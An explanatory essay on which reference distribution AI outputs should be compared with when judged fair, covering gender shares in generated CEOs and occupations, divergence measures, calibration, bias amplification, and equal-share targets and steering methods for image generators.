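# Choosing the Distribution Against Which AI Outputs Are Judged Fair or Aligned

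## What a reference distribution is and where one is needed

People who call an AI system's outputs biased, fair or representative are comparing the distribution of those outputs with another distribution, often without naming the second one. A distribution is a list of possible outcomes with the share that falls to each, such as 60% women and 40% men. A reference distribution is the one someone proposes comparing the outputs with, and it describes a real or imagined population. The choice matters for automated decisions about loans and jobs, for who appears in generated stories and pictures, and for how chatbots answer questions on which people disagree.

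In a small test for *Who Should Be Generated?*, Zheng, He and colleagues (2026) asked six language models 30 times each to create "a CEO in the United States". (A language model is a system that writes text in reply to a request, called a prompt.) The models included OpenAI's GPT-5.6, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 and Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Max. The prompt did not specify the character's gender, and between 77% and 100% of the characters were women, depending on the model.

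Whether that is too many depends on what you compare it with. Women make up 33.0% of current chief executives in the United States and 49.8% of the country's residents. If the two genders should have equal shares, the figure is 50%. Or perhaps there is no correct percentage, and the 77% to 100% only describes what the models do.

Even the factual figures depend on whom one counts. The 33.0% comes from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, whose 2025 count covers about 1.8 million chief executives, most of whom must run fairly small organisations. In the 2026 Fortune 500, a ranking of the largest American companies by revenue, women ran 55 companies, or 11%. *A record 34 women now run Fortune Global 500 companies* (Hinchliffe, 2026) puts the share at 6.8% for the 500 largest companies in the world. There are therefore at least three defensible figures for the share of CEOs who are women, and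 the largest is about five times the smallest. The figure for residents varies less. Zheng and colleagues took their 49.8% from United Nations estimates, while the Census Bureau's *United States* page gives 50.9%.

### Why one invented character cannot be wrong

Suppose a model writes a paragraph about an invented character, Margaret, who runs a trucking company in Ohio. Zheng and colleagues point out that such a character has no true gender or other demographic identity, so no single output is an error, whether the model writes about Margaret or Martin. A single medical diagnosis, however, can be wrong, because the patient either has the disease or does not.

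People can assess the pattern over many outputs. Thirty outputs are enough to show a strong pattern, but not to distinguish a model that gives 50% women from one that gives 45%. A process with even odds of a woman or a man would produce 23 or more women (77%) in only about one of every 380 sets of 30, so luck is a poor explanation even for the lowest result in the CEO test.

The pattern also depends on the prompt as well as the model. In a separate experiment, Zheng and colleagues had the same six models invent nurses, engineers and CEOs in four places. When the prompt did not mention gender, Gemini 3.5 Flash produced women 79% of the time. When the prompt asked the model to state the character's gender, without suggesting one, the share fell to 48%. For Qwen3.7-Max, the same change raised the share from 57% to 79%. A claim that a model "mostly generates women" therefore needs to specify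 the prompt.

### References and targets

The 33.0% is a fact about the labour market. It becomes a target distribution when somebody adopts it as the standard that outputs ought to meet. Two people can agree on the figure and still disagree about whether invented CEOs should follow it, and a more accurate labour survey would not settle their disagreement. Turning a reference into a target requires an argument based on what the outputs are for. A researcher using a model to simulate the American workforce has a reason to want 33.0% that a novelist may lack.

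Using 50% as the standard needs an argument just as much as using 49.8% does. Equal shares describe an imagined population in which every group is the same size, and 50% isn't justified by being a round number. A statistical office can measure the 49.8%, but that alone doesn't make it a standard.

Researchers do not always take this step explicitly. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Analysis in Unconditional Image Generative Models*, define the bias of an attribute as the gap between its observed share and its expected share in an "ideal reference distribution". "Reference" suggests a description and "ideal" suggests a standard, so the definition assumes that someone has already decided which description should be the standard. Smith, Thirugnana Sambandham and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalizing Fairness in Text-to-Image Models*, a survey of research on image generators, separate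 the two by reserving "bias" for a measured gap and "fairness" for a norm. Most of the studies they reviewed that set a norm for who appears in images used either equal shares or workforce and census figures. They judged that one family of audits lacked a good justification for its equal-shares target. They also note that a target alone does not determine a pass or a fail, because someone must still decide how large a deviation from it is acceptable.

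Some useful measurements need a reference and no target at all. Smith and colleagues cite a study in which the prompt "engineer" produced about 10% women, although women made up 25% of the engineers in the training data (the pictures from which the model learned). The model lowered the share by 15 percentage points, and that figure stays the same whatever share anyone considers ideal. The algebra, which Zhang and colleagues set out, is short:

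$$(\text{output share} - \text{ideal}) - (\text{training share} - \text{ideal}) = \text{output share} - \text{training share}$$

The ideal distribution cancels out when we measure how much a model's outputs differ from its data, but we need it to judge whether the change was for the worse. A person whose target is 50% will think it was, and a person whose target is 10% will think the model improved on its data.

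### Measuring the distance

A group is a set of people who share an attribute that the evaluator uses to sort outputs, such as women, Hindus, or people over 60. The evaluator has to choose the groups before measuring anything and make the categories used for the outputs match those in the reference distribution, which is difficult. For example, Zheng and colleagues determine a character's gender from explicit evidence in the text, such as pronouns or the word "mother", while the population figures they use for comparison record sex as reported by official sources. They treat the match as an approximation.

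A base rate is the share of a group that has some property. For example, 33.0% of chief executives are women. The share of working women who are chief executives is a different base rate, under 1% according to the Bureau's figures. The two are easy to confuse, but an argument based on one does not apply to the other.

A divergence is a number for how far one distribution lies from another, and it is zero when they are the same. The simplest to compute is total variation distance. For each group, take the difference between its share of the outputs and its share of the reference, ignore the sign, add up the differences, and halve the sum:

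$$TV(q, p) = \tfrac{1}{2} \sum_a |q(a) - p(a)|$$

Here *q* is the distribution of outputs, *p* is the reference, and *a* runs over the groups. The sum is halved because each character too many in one group is matched by one too few in another, so the sum counts each mismatch twice.

A model gives 90% women and 10% men, while current chief executives are 33.0% women and 67.0% men. The shares of women and men each differ by 0.57, and the distance is half the sum of those differences, or 0.57. This means 57 of every 100 characters would have to change gender for the outputs to match. The distance is 0.402 against residents and 0.40 against equal shares. The table also includes a second model, made up for comparison, that gives 40% women.

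| Reference distribution | Share of women | Distance from a model giving 90% women | Distance from a model giving 40% women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current chief executives | 33.0% | 0.57 (too many women) | 0.07 (too many women) |
| Residents | 49.8% | 0.402 (too many women) | 0.098 (too few women) |
| Equal shares | 50% | 0.40 (too many women) | 0.10 (too few women) |

Under all three references, the 90% model's outputs should shift in the same direction, and the choice of reference affects only how far. For the 40% model, the choice also determines the direction. Matching current chief executives would require fewer women, while equal shares would require more. Someone who thinks no target applies would have no distance to compute.

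Resident shares and equal shares are nearly the same in this table only because women are about half the population. They differ widely for religion. In the US data that Zheng and colleagues use, Muslims are about 1% of residents, but equal shares across the seven religious categories would put them at about 14%.

Total variation is one of several divergences, and their values can't be compared directly, so a distance of 0.56 between a model and a population means little unless the reader knows which divergence was used. Zheng and colleagues mainly report the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which also runs from 0 to 1. On the same outputs and targets, GPT-5.6 scores 0.561 by Jensen–Shannon and 0.695 by total variation.

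### Where a target enters

Automated decisions about real people are the oldest case. Suppose 600 men and 400 women apply to a bank for loans, and the bank's software approves 500 of them. Demographic parity, a well-known criterion, requires that each group receive the favourable decision at the same rate, which here means approving 300 men and 200 women. The approved borrowers then have the same mix as the applicants, so the applicant pool is the target, though people rarely describe it that way. Someone else might compare the approved borrowers with the people who would repay, so each group's repayment rate would matter. A third person might object to the applicant pool itself if the bank's reputation discouraged women from applying.

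Unlike invented characters, loan applicants are real people. The bank can know their groups in advance, and each borrower later repays or defaults. Refusing someone who would have repaid is a mistake about that person. Zheng and colleagues examined thirteen standard fairness criteria for decisions and found that none provides a target for invented people, because the criteria depend on things such as real individuals, a known group for each, or an outcome to check against.

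Image generators also need a reference distribution for the people and scenes they produce. A prompt for "a doctor" or "a wedding" leaves most of the picture unspecified, so the model has to fill it in. The results can overrepresent or underrepresent a group. Smith and colleagues report that image generators have often shown fewer women and minorities in high-status jobs than workforce statistics would suggest, the opposite of what the text models did with CEOs. A developer who wants to adjust this needs a target proportion, even if nobody writes it down. One common fix detects a neutral job title in the prompt and adds a randomly chosen description, so that "engineer" becomes "Latino engineer" before the prompt reaches the model. Whoever sets the probabilities for that random choice is also setting a target.

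The target is harder to see when answers are trained on human preferences. Developers shape many chatbots with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare two answers to the same prompt and pick the one they prefer. Developers use many thousands of these choices to train a second model, called a reward model, to predict which answer people would favour. They then adjust the chatbot over many rounds so that its answers earn higher scores from the reward model. This brings the chatbot's answers closer to what the raters liked, in tone and length as well as content.

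The raters are a population whose preferences have a distribution, even though nobody in this process chooses a demographic percentage. If 70% of them like blunt answers and 30% like gentle ones, training will tend to favour bluntness, and a different set of raters might have produced a gentler chatbot. Whether to match the raters, the chatbot's users or the public of some country is the same question as in the CEO example, but about preferences instead of gender. Developers also have to decide how to combine conflicting preferences, since always giving the majority's favourite answer is different from giving each answer as often as people favour it.

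### The candidate targets

Most proposals for what outputs should match fall under one of four targets, and some people reject the idea of a governing target altogether:

- Matching the world as it is means that outputs follow the current facts about whatever they depict, so 33.0% of invented American chief executives would be women.
- An equal-category target gives each of *k* groups 1/*k* of the outputs, whatever its size in the population.
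- A population-proportional target sets each group's share of the outputs equal to its share of a named population, such as the residents of a country or the users of a product.
- A corrected-world target is the distribution that would hold if specified injustices had not occurred, which someone has to estimate because no statistical office can observe it.
- On the remaining view no single distribution should govern, and people should judge outputs by other means or let the standard vary with the use.

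## Matching the world as it is

The case for this target is clearest when an output is a prediction. Suppose all you know about someone is that they are a chief executive in the United States, and you have to give the probability that they are a woman. Call your answer *q* and the true share *p*. A common penalty for forecasts is the square of the error, which on average comes to

$$p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2 = (q-p)^2 + p(1-p)$$

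The last term reflects how mixed the group is, and no answer can reduce it. The term before it is zero only when *q* equals *p*. When *p* is 33%, the expected loss is 0.221 for an answer of 33% and 0.25 for an answer of 50%. Any ideal that moves the answer away from the base rate makes the forecast worse.

A similar argument applies to stories and pictures. People form an impression of who nurses or judges are from the many invented characters they see. If the outputs match the base rates, that impression should be roughly accurate. If half the chief executives in generated pictures were women, viewers might wrongly conclude that women were no longer underrepresented in that job.

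Another argument for matching the world as it is concerns who decides how society ought to look. A few companies make most of the widely used models. A developer who matches a published figure does not have to make that decision, and can point to a source that anyone can check. Critics reply that this is status quo neutrality (treating the existing distribution as the neutral starting point), and that the starting point is itself a choice.

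### Calibration

Calibration is the usual test of whether a system's probabilities match the world. Among the cases given a probability of 70%, 70% should turn out positive, and likewise for every other probability. If *S* is the probability the system gives and *Y* is 1 when the outcome happens, then for every value *s*

$$P(Y=1 \mid S=s) = s$$

Within-group calibration asks this of each group *g* separately:

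$$P(Y=1 \mid S=s,\ G=g) = s$$

Suppose a bank's software estimates that each of 100 men and 100 women has a 70% chance of repaying a loan. Later, 80 of the men and 60 of the women repay. The overall repayment rate is 140 out of 200, or 70%, so the software is calibrated overall at this score. It is not calibrated within groups, because 70% was too low for the men and too high for the women. A lender relying on the score would treat the men as riskier than they were.

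If a score is calibrated within a group, its average in that group equals the group's base rate. Software calibrated within each group must therefore give higher scores on average to whichever group repays more often. A developer who wanted equal average scores would have to give up calibration for at least one group. But keeping calibration generally leads to different error rates in groups whose base rates differ.

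Calibration is also a fairly weak guarantee. Software that gave every man 80% and every woman 60% would pass the within-group test in this example but would be useless for telling a reliable woman from an unreliable one. A good predictor has to be calibrated and also separate people who will repay from people who won't.

For a generator, the share of outputs with a given trait takes the place of the stated probability. A model that depicts 33% of its American CEOs as women is like a forecaster who says there is a 33% chance that an American CEO is a woman.

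### Audits against labour statistics

Researchers who use this target mostly follow the same procedure. They pick a set of occupations, write prompts that don't specify gender, generate many outputs for each, and label the gender of each person shown. They then subtract a gender's official share of the occupation's workforce from its share of the people shown.

Naik and Nushi (2023), in *Social Biases through the Text-to-Image Generation Lens*, compared the share of women in generated images of 43 occupations with US figures, using OpenAI's DALL-E 2 and the openly available Stable Diffusion. The share was within 5 percentage points of the US figure for only eight occupations with DALL-E 2 and seven with Stable Diffusion. Relative to the US figures, DALL-E 2 showed too few women as bus drivers and too many as telemarketers, and Stable Diffusion showed too many women as pilots and police officers.

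A larger audit found a more consistent skew towards men. Gupta and Brown (2026), in *Newer Is Not Fairer*, generated 8,000 images of 20 occupations with four versions of Stable Diffusion, using five differently worded prompts. Face-analysis software labelled 76.4% of the people as men. Half the occupations were traditionally male and half traditionally female, and about half the people would have been women if the images had matched the workforce. The average shortfall of women ranged from 20.4 percentage points in the newest version to 31.2 in the one before it. The gaps for some occupations were much larger. Women are 92% of American hair stylists, but only 31% of the hair stylists generated by one version. The labelling is a weak point because a single reviewer checked only 50 of the images. However, the reviewer agreed with the software on 48 of them, and errors on that scale could not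 produce gaps this large.

The verdict on the same data depends heavily on the target. Gupta and Brown also score each version by how far its share of men is from 50%, averaged over the occupations. The oldest version scores 28.9 and the newest 29.1, so there was no improvement by that measure. Against the workforce, the average shortfall fell from 27.1 points to 20.4. Based on the workforce shares they list, a model that copied the workforce exactly would score about 31 on the distance from 50%. That is worse than either version, because most of the 20 occupations are heavily male or heavily female.

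Contreras (2025), in *Automated Evaluation of Gender Bias Across 13 Large Multimodal Models*, tested commercial image generators on 75 professions, grouped by whether people stereotypically associate them with men, women or neither.

| Type of profession | Men in the US workforce | Men in generated images |
|---|---|---|
| Stereotypically male | 81.1% | 93.0% |
| No strong stereotype | 49.8% | 68.3% |
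| Stereotypically female | 17.0% | 22.5% |

Contreras concludes that the models amplify occupational stereotypes. That fits the results for stereotypically male professions, but in stereotypically female ones the images contained more men than the workforce does, so the images were slightly less stereotyped than the workforce. Contreras also reports a general tilt towards men, which fits all three rows better. The models differed a lot, from 46.7% men overall for Runway's Gen-4 to 73.3% for Recraft V3, so the tilt is not inevitable. The workforce figures deserve some caution because they are medians of figures that four language models looked up. The audit also used testing software from Contreras's own company, Aymara.

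Language models miss the base rates too, but not always in the same direction. In the CEO test by Zheng and colleagues, all six models made far more than 33% of the characters women. Wang, Brignac and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Stereotype and Deviation Biases in Large Language Models*, asked four models to write profiles of people and compared their politics, religion and other attributes with real-world shares. OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini made all 500 people with women's names liberal, and 99.8% of the 500 with men's names. When the prompt described the person as a Baby Boomer, Meta's llama-3.1-70b made every person conservative, though no real generation is that uniform. Wang and colleagues treat the real-world shares only as a description, and note that reproducing them may not be desirable.

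### Bias amplification

Bias amplification occurs when outputs are more skewed than a baseline, either the world or the training data. Optimizing for accuracy can cause it. Suppose a system must guess the gender of individual American chief executives, 33% of whom are women. If it guesses "woman" at random 33% of the time, it will be right about 56% of the time (0.33² + 0.67²). If it always guesses "man", it will be right 67% of the time. The most accurate strategy for single guesses therefore produces only men, although a third of the chief executives are women. A forecaster can avoid this by stating a probability, but a picture of a chief executive has to show a particular person.

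*How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) reports an experiment that produced the effect in a simple setting. Fifty people judged whether arrays of 12 faces looked more sad or more happy on average. Half the arrays were sadder, but people chose "more sad" 53% of the time. The researchers trained an image classifier, a program that sorts pictures into categories, on those answers, and it chose "more sad" for 65% of new arrays. They then varied the quality of the training labels. When the labels were correct except for a bias of 3 percentage points toward "more sad", the classifier's bias was also 3 points. When the labels were random with the same bias, the classifier chose "more sad" every time. The images did not help predict the random labels, so always choosing the more common label was the most accurate policy available.

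Some results from image generators look similar, though the generators don't work exactly like this. *HumanCentric-Scenes-AI* (2026) describes a test in which Midjourney made one image for each of 67 occupation names. Only 11 of the images showed a woman. Official gender shares were available for eight of those 11 occupations, and most workers are women in seven of the eight. This is roughly the pattern we would expect if the generator picked the likeliest gender each time. One image per occupation is too few to measure how often Midjourney shows women in any single occupation.

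Evidence of amplification relative to the training data is less settled. In the earlier example, "engineer" gave about 10% women from data with 25%, but Zhang and colleagues cite other work that attributed most of the shift to differences between users' prompts and the captions on the training pictures. To isolate the generator's effect, they trained their own generators on celebrity portraits and fashion photographs, without text. For clear-cut attributes, the average shift from data to output was as small as 0.71 percentage points for the portraits and 0.98 for the fashion photographs. For attributes that come in degrees, it was at least 3.25 and 4.73 points. The labelling software accounts for part of this difference, because when many pictures lie close to its cut-off, a slight change in the pictures moves many of them across it. In text-guided generators, another likely cause of shifts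 is guidance, a technique that makes pictures fit the prompt more closely and reduces their variety.

A generator can also copy its training data faithfully and still exaggerate real-world imbalances, because pictures on the web are already skewed. In *Online images amplify gender bias*, Guilbeault, Delecourt and colleagues (2024) compared Google Images results with US labour statistics for 685 occupations. On average, men made up about 54% of workers in an occupation and 57.5% of the faces in its images (converted from the researchers' scale of −1 for all women to 1 for all men). An older comparison by Kay and colleagues, described by Naik and Nushi, found that an occupation with 50% women would have about 45% women in image search results. Both gaps are much smaller than those in the generator audits.

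This weakens the claim that matching the world spares the developer from intervening. If the developer does nothing, the output depends on the training pictures and the generator, and it usually differs noticeably from the labour statistics. Reaching 33% takes as much deliberate adjustment as reaching 50%, although the developer doesn't have to invent the number.

### Which part of the world

The developer still has to choose which figure to match. Women are 11% of Fortune 500 chief executives but 33% of all American chief executives. The prompt "a CEO" doesn't specify either group, and accurate counts of both don't show which one the user meant.

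Philosophers call this the reference class problem. Every person or event belongs to many classes, and its probability depends on which one we use. The problem is best known as an objection to the view that probabilities are simply frequencies, but the philosopher Alan Hájek argued in *The Reference Class Problem Is Your Problem Too* (2007) that it affects every account of probability informative enough to guide decisions. He answered that probability is always relative to a condition. On this view, the probability that a CEO is a woman has one value given that the person runs a Fortune 500 company and another given that the person is any American chief executive. We no longer have to ask which figure is the real one, but Hájek conceded that we still have to work out which to rely on.

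A traditional rule, from the philosopher Hans Reichenbach, is to use the narrowest class for which reliable statistics exist. This works fairly well for loan applicants, because a bank knows a lot about them. For a fictional head of an Ohio trucking company, the class soon becomes so narrow that nobody has collected statistics on it. A prompt with only the word "CEO" has no details that could narrow the class.

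An auditor's base rate for an occupation depends on which jobs the label covers and which year the data come from. In Gupta and Brown's audit, "cleaner" could mean janitors and building cleaners, about 29% of whom are women, or maids and housekeeping cleaners, about 89% of whom are. They used a weighted average of 46% and warned readers to treat it with caution. The 48% base rate for "scientist" combines physicists, who are about 20% women, with psychologists, who are about 75%. Their 2023 figure for chief executives is 31%, while the 2025 figure is 33%.

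The choice of comparison group often changes only the size of the error. The Stable Diffusion versions depicted between 8% and 20% of cleaners as women, which is too few compared with either janitors or housekeepers, but the gap ranges from 9 to 81 percentage points depending on the version and the comparison group. Sometimes the choice also changes the direction of the error, since a model that depicted 40% of cleaners as women would show too many women compared with janitors and too few compared with housekeepers.

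A more specific prompt, such as "the CEO of a Fortune 500 company", can leave little doubt about which class the user means. Otherwise the developer has to guess which class users have in mind, or mix the possible classes in some proportion. Choosing that proportion would require evidence about users, such as which kind of cleaner they expected to see, which labour statistics don't provide.

### Unequal access and declared purposes

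Zheng and colleagues object to using the present holders of a job as the standard for invented characters, even when the class is right and the count is perfect. Who holds a job depends on education, barriers to entry and promotion, personnel practices and discrimination. A workforce survey can measure the result accurately without showing which of these causes were fair. It could find that 33% of chief executives are women whether companies passed over qualified women, fewer women wanted the job, or both. The figure's accuracy is therefore not enough reason to make characters in stories match it.

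A defender of base rates can accept all of this and still deny that copying a distribution endorses its causes. A novel about today's executives, for example, may show mostly men in order to criticise the imbalance. Zheng and colleagues agree that matching a distribution need not mean endorsing it, but they argue that using workforce figures makes matching the workforce the goal, and that someone should state and defend that goal.

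Users often have a reason to want outputs that match the world as it is. An economist who uses a language model to simulate how executives would respond to a new parental-leave law needs simulated executives who resemble the real ones. If 50% of them were women, the simulation would give the wrong answer about the actual workforce. A teacher who asks for a picture of an American boardroom in 1950 wants to show who was in it. In both cases, the results of unequal access are part of what the user wants to see. Zheng and colleagues name workforce simulation and historical reconstruction as cases where matching the observed shares may be the declared aim.

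This reply doesn't cover the person who types "a CEO" into an image generator to decorate a slide. Even if that person implicitly wants a realistic picture, they may want a typical one, and if the generator gives everyone the typical picture, all the CEOs will be men. For 33% of the pictures to show women, a third of users would have to receive a less typical one. Only the overall effect on viewers could justify this, since no individual user asked for it.

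Lending is an easier case for the defender because the purpose is clear. A lender wants to know who will repay, and a borrower who can't repay may be harmed by getting the loan. The objection about unequal access still has some force, since low pay caused by discrimination can lower a group's repayment rate, but a forecast that ignored the lower rate wouldn't raise anyone's pay.

### Whether mirroring entrenches

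A further objection is that outputs that match the world help keep it as it is. If people mostly see male surgeons, women may conclude that surgery is not for them, and hospitals may find male applicants more convincing. *Seeing Is Believing?*, an audit comparing AI images of medical specialists with the British trainee workforce, raises this concern about women in surgery and a similar one about men in obstetrics and gynaecology. The objection holds only if such images change what people believe and do.

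Several experiments show that they can. *Representativeness and face-ism* reports that Kay and colleagues (2015) found image search results could shift people's perception of the gender make-up of occupations by about 7%. The effect is modest, and a change in perception does not necessarily change anyone's career or hiring decisions.

Vlasceanu and Amodio (2022), in *Propagation of societal gender inequality by internet search algorithms*, came closer to measuring behaviour. They first found that image searches for "person" showed more men in countries with greater gender inequality (Reynolds, 2022, *Online search algorithms reflect*). They then showed people sets of images with either low or high gender inequality. Those who saw the low-inequality sets judged hiring in a profession to be more even-handed and were more likely to choose a woman as a job candidate (World Economic Forum, 2022).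 This is probably the best evidence for a cycle in which an unequal society produces images that help to maintain it. However, about half the people in most countries are women, so search results for "person" that show mostly men don't match the world, and the mismatch is greater where women have less power.

The 2024 study by Guilbeault and colleagues included an experiment with 423 Americans. Some searched Google for images of 22 occupations in science, technology and the arts, others searched Google News for text about them, and a control group searched for unrelated things such as apples and guitars. Everyone then rated which gender they associated with each occupation, again from −1 to 1. The image group's ratings were more strongly gendered than those of either other group, by 0.06 on average. For the occupation "model", the average rating was −0.32 in the text group and −0.62 in the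 image group.

An effect of 0.06 is small on a scale where the strongest possible association is 1, though participants saw pictures in only one session. The researchers also gave an implicit association test, which is meant to measure attitudes by how quickly people pair words such as "woman" and "science". The image group showed more bias than the control group, and still did three days later, but its difference from the text group was not statistically significant. Psychologists dispute the reliability of this test, and the researchers call these results only suggestive.

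In this experiment, participants who uploaded a gendered image gave more strongly gendered ratings than those who uploaded a gendered text about the same occupation (0.41 against 0.35), even after the researchers controlled for how skewed the material was. A photograph of a doctor usually shows gender, which a text can leave out. Accurate pictures might therefore strengthen an association more than accurate text would, which would be a problem for defenders of mirroring.

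Glickman and Sharot tested whether seeing AI-generated images changes people's judgments. Stable Diffusion produced White men in 85% of its pictures of financial managers, although only 44.3% of American financial managers are men of any race. One hundred people repeatedly chose which of six faces, of different races and genders, was most likely to belong to a financial manager. After briefly viewing the generated pictures, they chose White men 38.2% of the time, up from 32.4%. In a control group that viewed abstract patterns instead, the figure went from 28.4% to 27.3%. The researchers measured the change immediately and say they do not know how long it lasts.

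These pictures exaggerated the real imbalance, so the experiment is evidence against amplifying an imbalance but didn't test mirroring it accurately. Another of their experiments supports accuracy, at least by analogy. People estimated what percentage of moving dots was travelling to the right. Working alongside an accurate algorithm cut their average error from 15.0 to 13.5 percentage points, while a biased algorithm shifted their own estimates in the direction of its bias. The analogy is limited because beliefs about who becomes a manager may affect who becomes one, whereas watching the dots doesn't change how they move.

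Matching the world can also remove a stereotype. *Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models* (Guilbeault, Delecourt and Desikan, 2025) reports that women looked younger than men across occupations and social roles in nearly 1.4 million online images and videos. US census data show no systematic age difference between women and men in the workforce. In production and service industries, women were older than men in every census year examined, but Google Images showed the men as older. When the researchers had ChatGPT write résumés, applicants with women's names were on average 1.6 years younger and had 0.9 fewer years of experience than those with men's names. Anyone who wants to correct this can use the census as the target, without a separate ideal.

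The same researchers ran an experiment with 459 Americans, who searched for pictures of occupations and then estimated the average age of people in them. For the same occupation, participants who had uploaded a picture of a woman gave estimates 5.46 years lower than those who had uploaded a picture of a man. This difference probably overstates the pictures' influence, because participants chose which picture to upload. In the control group, people who thought of an occupation as female estimated its average age to be 2.15 years lower. With controls for the occupation and the participant, seeing pictures widened the gap by a further 0.84 years.

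None of these experiments compared accurate images with equal-share images, which is the comparison the objection needs. A simple model shows what would be at stake. Let *p* be the share of women in an occupation this year, *m* their share in the images people see, *d* the yearly change from all other causes, and *k* the strength of the images' pull:

$$p_{\text{next year}} = p + d + k(m - p)$$

If the images match the world, *m* equals *p*, the last term disappears, and the images neither slow the change nor speed it up. If they show too few women, they hold back women's share. Suppose other causes add 1 percentage point a year and *k* is 0.1. Images that lag 10 points behind reality would then cancel the whole gain. These numbers are invented, and the model leaves out the possibility that pictures make gender more salient even when they show the right share of women.

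Training data probably lags behind the current workforce, because generators learn from pictures that accumulated over many years. A developer could remove this lag by matching the images to this year's labour statistics instead of the training data. Under this model, the images would no longer hold down women's share of occupations where they are a minority, but they would not raise it either, as images with equal numbers of women and men might.

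## Giving every group an equal share

Researchers trying to make image generators fairer often aim for equal shares, so that half the chief executives in generated images are women, regardless of labour statistics. Smith and colleagues call this "demographic parity" in their survey. In work on automated decisions, the same term means a different requirement, so a good argument for one may not support the other.

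### Equal rates and equal shares

Demographic parity for decisions compares rates. Write *Ŷ* = 1 for a favourable decision and *A* for the applicant's group. Then for any two groups *a* and *b*,

$$P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid A=a) = P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid A=b)$$

The equal-category target compares shares. If there are *k* groups, each group's share of the outputs, *q(a)*, should be

$$q(a) = \frac{1}{k}$$

Suppose 900 people from a large group and 100 people from a small group apply for 200 scholarships. Under demographic parity, both groups have a 20% success rate, so 180 scholarships go to the large group and 20 to the small one. An equal-category target would give each group 100 scholarships, enough for everyone in the small group but only 11% of the large one. The two requirements give the same result only when the groups have the same number of applicants.

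An image generator has no applicants, so asking it for parity can only mean asking for equal shares.

### The moral case for equal rates

Hertweck, Heitz and Loi (2020), in *On the Moral Justification of Statistical Parity*, build a moral defence of demographic parity and then look for cases where it fails. They separate a job candidate's potential at birth, the abilities the candidate has developed, and the evidence an employer sees, such as a CV. They use the term "life's bias" for the way schooling or family money can lead two groups with the same potential to develop different abilities. They call it "measurement bias" when misleading evidence makes two groups with the same abilities look different on paper.

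They conclude that a decision-maker should equalise rates if, and only if, the groups have equal potential and either measurement bias or *unjust* life's bias has made them look different. The underlying idea is that people shouldn't be disadvantaged by things they aren't responsible for. They illustrate it with a lending example from Reuben Binns, in which the records show that women have repaid loans less often than men. Perhaps lenders gave men more time to pay, so the records make equally reliable borrowers look different. Or perhaps women are more often single parents, which makes repayment harder. In the second case the records are accurate, but a woman who is refused a loan is still disadvantaged by social arrangements she did not choose.

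Two people can agree on every fact about the applicants and still disagree about whether the condition holds, because they disagree about what is "unjust". Suppose parents in one culture read more bedtime stories to their children, who then do better at school. Some philosophers think nobody has been wronged. Luck egalitarians disagree, because they regard inequalities as unjust when people aren't responsible for them.

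Hertweck and colleagues then give a counterexample in each direction. In one, discrimination has forced a group to live near polluting factories, so more of its babies have a severe disorder. A treatment during pregnancy cures the disorder but causes migraines, and a perfectly accurate test shows who needs it. Treating exactly those who need it means treating one group more often. Equalising the treatment rates would mean giving migraines to someone who doesn't need the treatment or withholding it from someone who does, and nobody would gain. Demographic parity is clearly wrong in this case, even though the conditions for it hold.

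In the other example, rescue drones save the most lives after a flood by going to a crowded city, which leaves people in the suburbs with perhaps a tenth of the chance of rescue that people in the city have. One group lives mostly in the suburbs, though not because of any injustice. Hertweck and colleagues argue that everyone has an equal claim to rescue, so the chances should be closer even if fewer people are saved. They admit that this example is less conclusive than the medical one. I think they're right, since many people would choose to save the larger number.

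Even where the defence works, it supports equal chances for people, which don't imply equal shares for groups. If nine-tenths of the flood victims lived in the city, giving everyone an equal chance of rescue would mean that nine-tenths of those rescued came from there. An invented chief executive also has no claim to the job, so equal shares in generated pictures need separate arguments.

### The case for equal shares

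If an image generator draws a man whenever someone types "doctor", men become the default and users have to ask specifically for a woman. *Imagen 3* (2024), Google's paper on its image generator, states the aim of producing images that reflect "that anyone can be a doctor or a nurse". This aim alone supports variety rather than equal shares, since a model that drew 40% women would also show that anyone can be a doctor. A defender of exactly equal shares can add that any other split makes one group more typical than another. Equal shares are the only target that stays the same when you swap the groups' names.

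Equal shares also make small groups more likely to appear. Suppose a user asks for ten American characters and the model picks each one's religion independently. If the model gives Muslims their population share of about 1%, the ten will include no Muslims about 90% of the time. With an equal share of about 14%, that falls to about 21%.

The practical argument for equal shares is that nobody has to find or defend a statistic, or decide which kind of CEO or cleaner a prompt refers to. Equal shares can also be applied to occupations without official statistics, including fictional ones such as dragon tamer.

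Researchers rarely make these arguments. Smith and colleagues call precise targets such as a 50/50 gender split "largely undefended" and warn that a model can reach 50/50 and still serve one group worse. For example, half of the surgeons in its images might be women, but their faces might be more distorted than the men's.

### How to steer a generator

Most current image generators are diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it over many steps until a picture appears. At each step, components called cross-attention layers let the words of the prompt influence different regions of the picture. Gaintseva, Achara and colleagues (2026), in *EquiSteer*, change the numbers that these layers produce, without retraining the model. For gender, the method works as follows:

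1. In advance, the researchers run contrasting prompts and compute a steering vector for each gender. This is a list of numbers that pushes the picture towards a man or a woman.
2. When a user enters a prompt, the software checks how strongly the first step already points towards either gender. If the signal is above a threshold, as it should be for "a male nurse", the software leaves the picture alone.
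3. Otherwise it picks a gender at random, with probability 1/2 for each. For an attribute with *n* values, the probability is 1/*n*.
4. At every layer and step, it removes whatever gender signal is already there and adds the steering vector for the gender it picked.

If *h* is a layer's original output, *s* the steering vector and *α* the strength of the push, the last step is

$$h_{\text{new}} = h - (\text{the part of } h \text{ that carries gender}) + \alpha s$$

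Gaintseva and colleagues tested this on Stable Diffusion 1.5 with eight occupations and 1,000 images of each, and used software to label gender. Four of the occupations show the range of results:

| Occupation | Gender in the minority | Share before | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|
| CEO | Women | 3.0% | 48.3% |
| Technician | Women | 0.7% | 37.5% |
| Teacher | Men | 22.2% | 42.1% |
| Nurse | Men | 0.7% | 43.2% |

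Across all eight occupations, the average distance from 50% fell from 40.3 percentage points to 5.1. Without the check in step 2, the method often overrode the gender specified in the prompt, especially if it was male. With the check, about 99% of the pictures showed the requested gender.

In *FairGen*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2024) train a small add-on for each gender and switch one on at random for each picture. In a sample of 15 pictures of "a worker", the ratio of men to women went from 13:2 to 8:7, as close to equal as 15 pictures can get. A sample that small proves little, but they also tested 10,000 pictures of 100 occupations. Their scores imply that about 80% of the original model's pictures showed men, and that the add-ons brought the share to within half a percentage point of the target.

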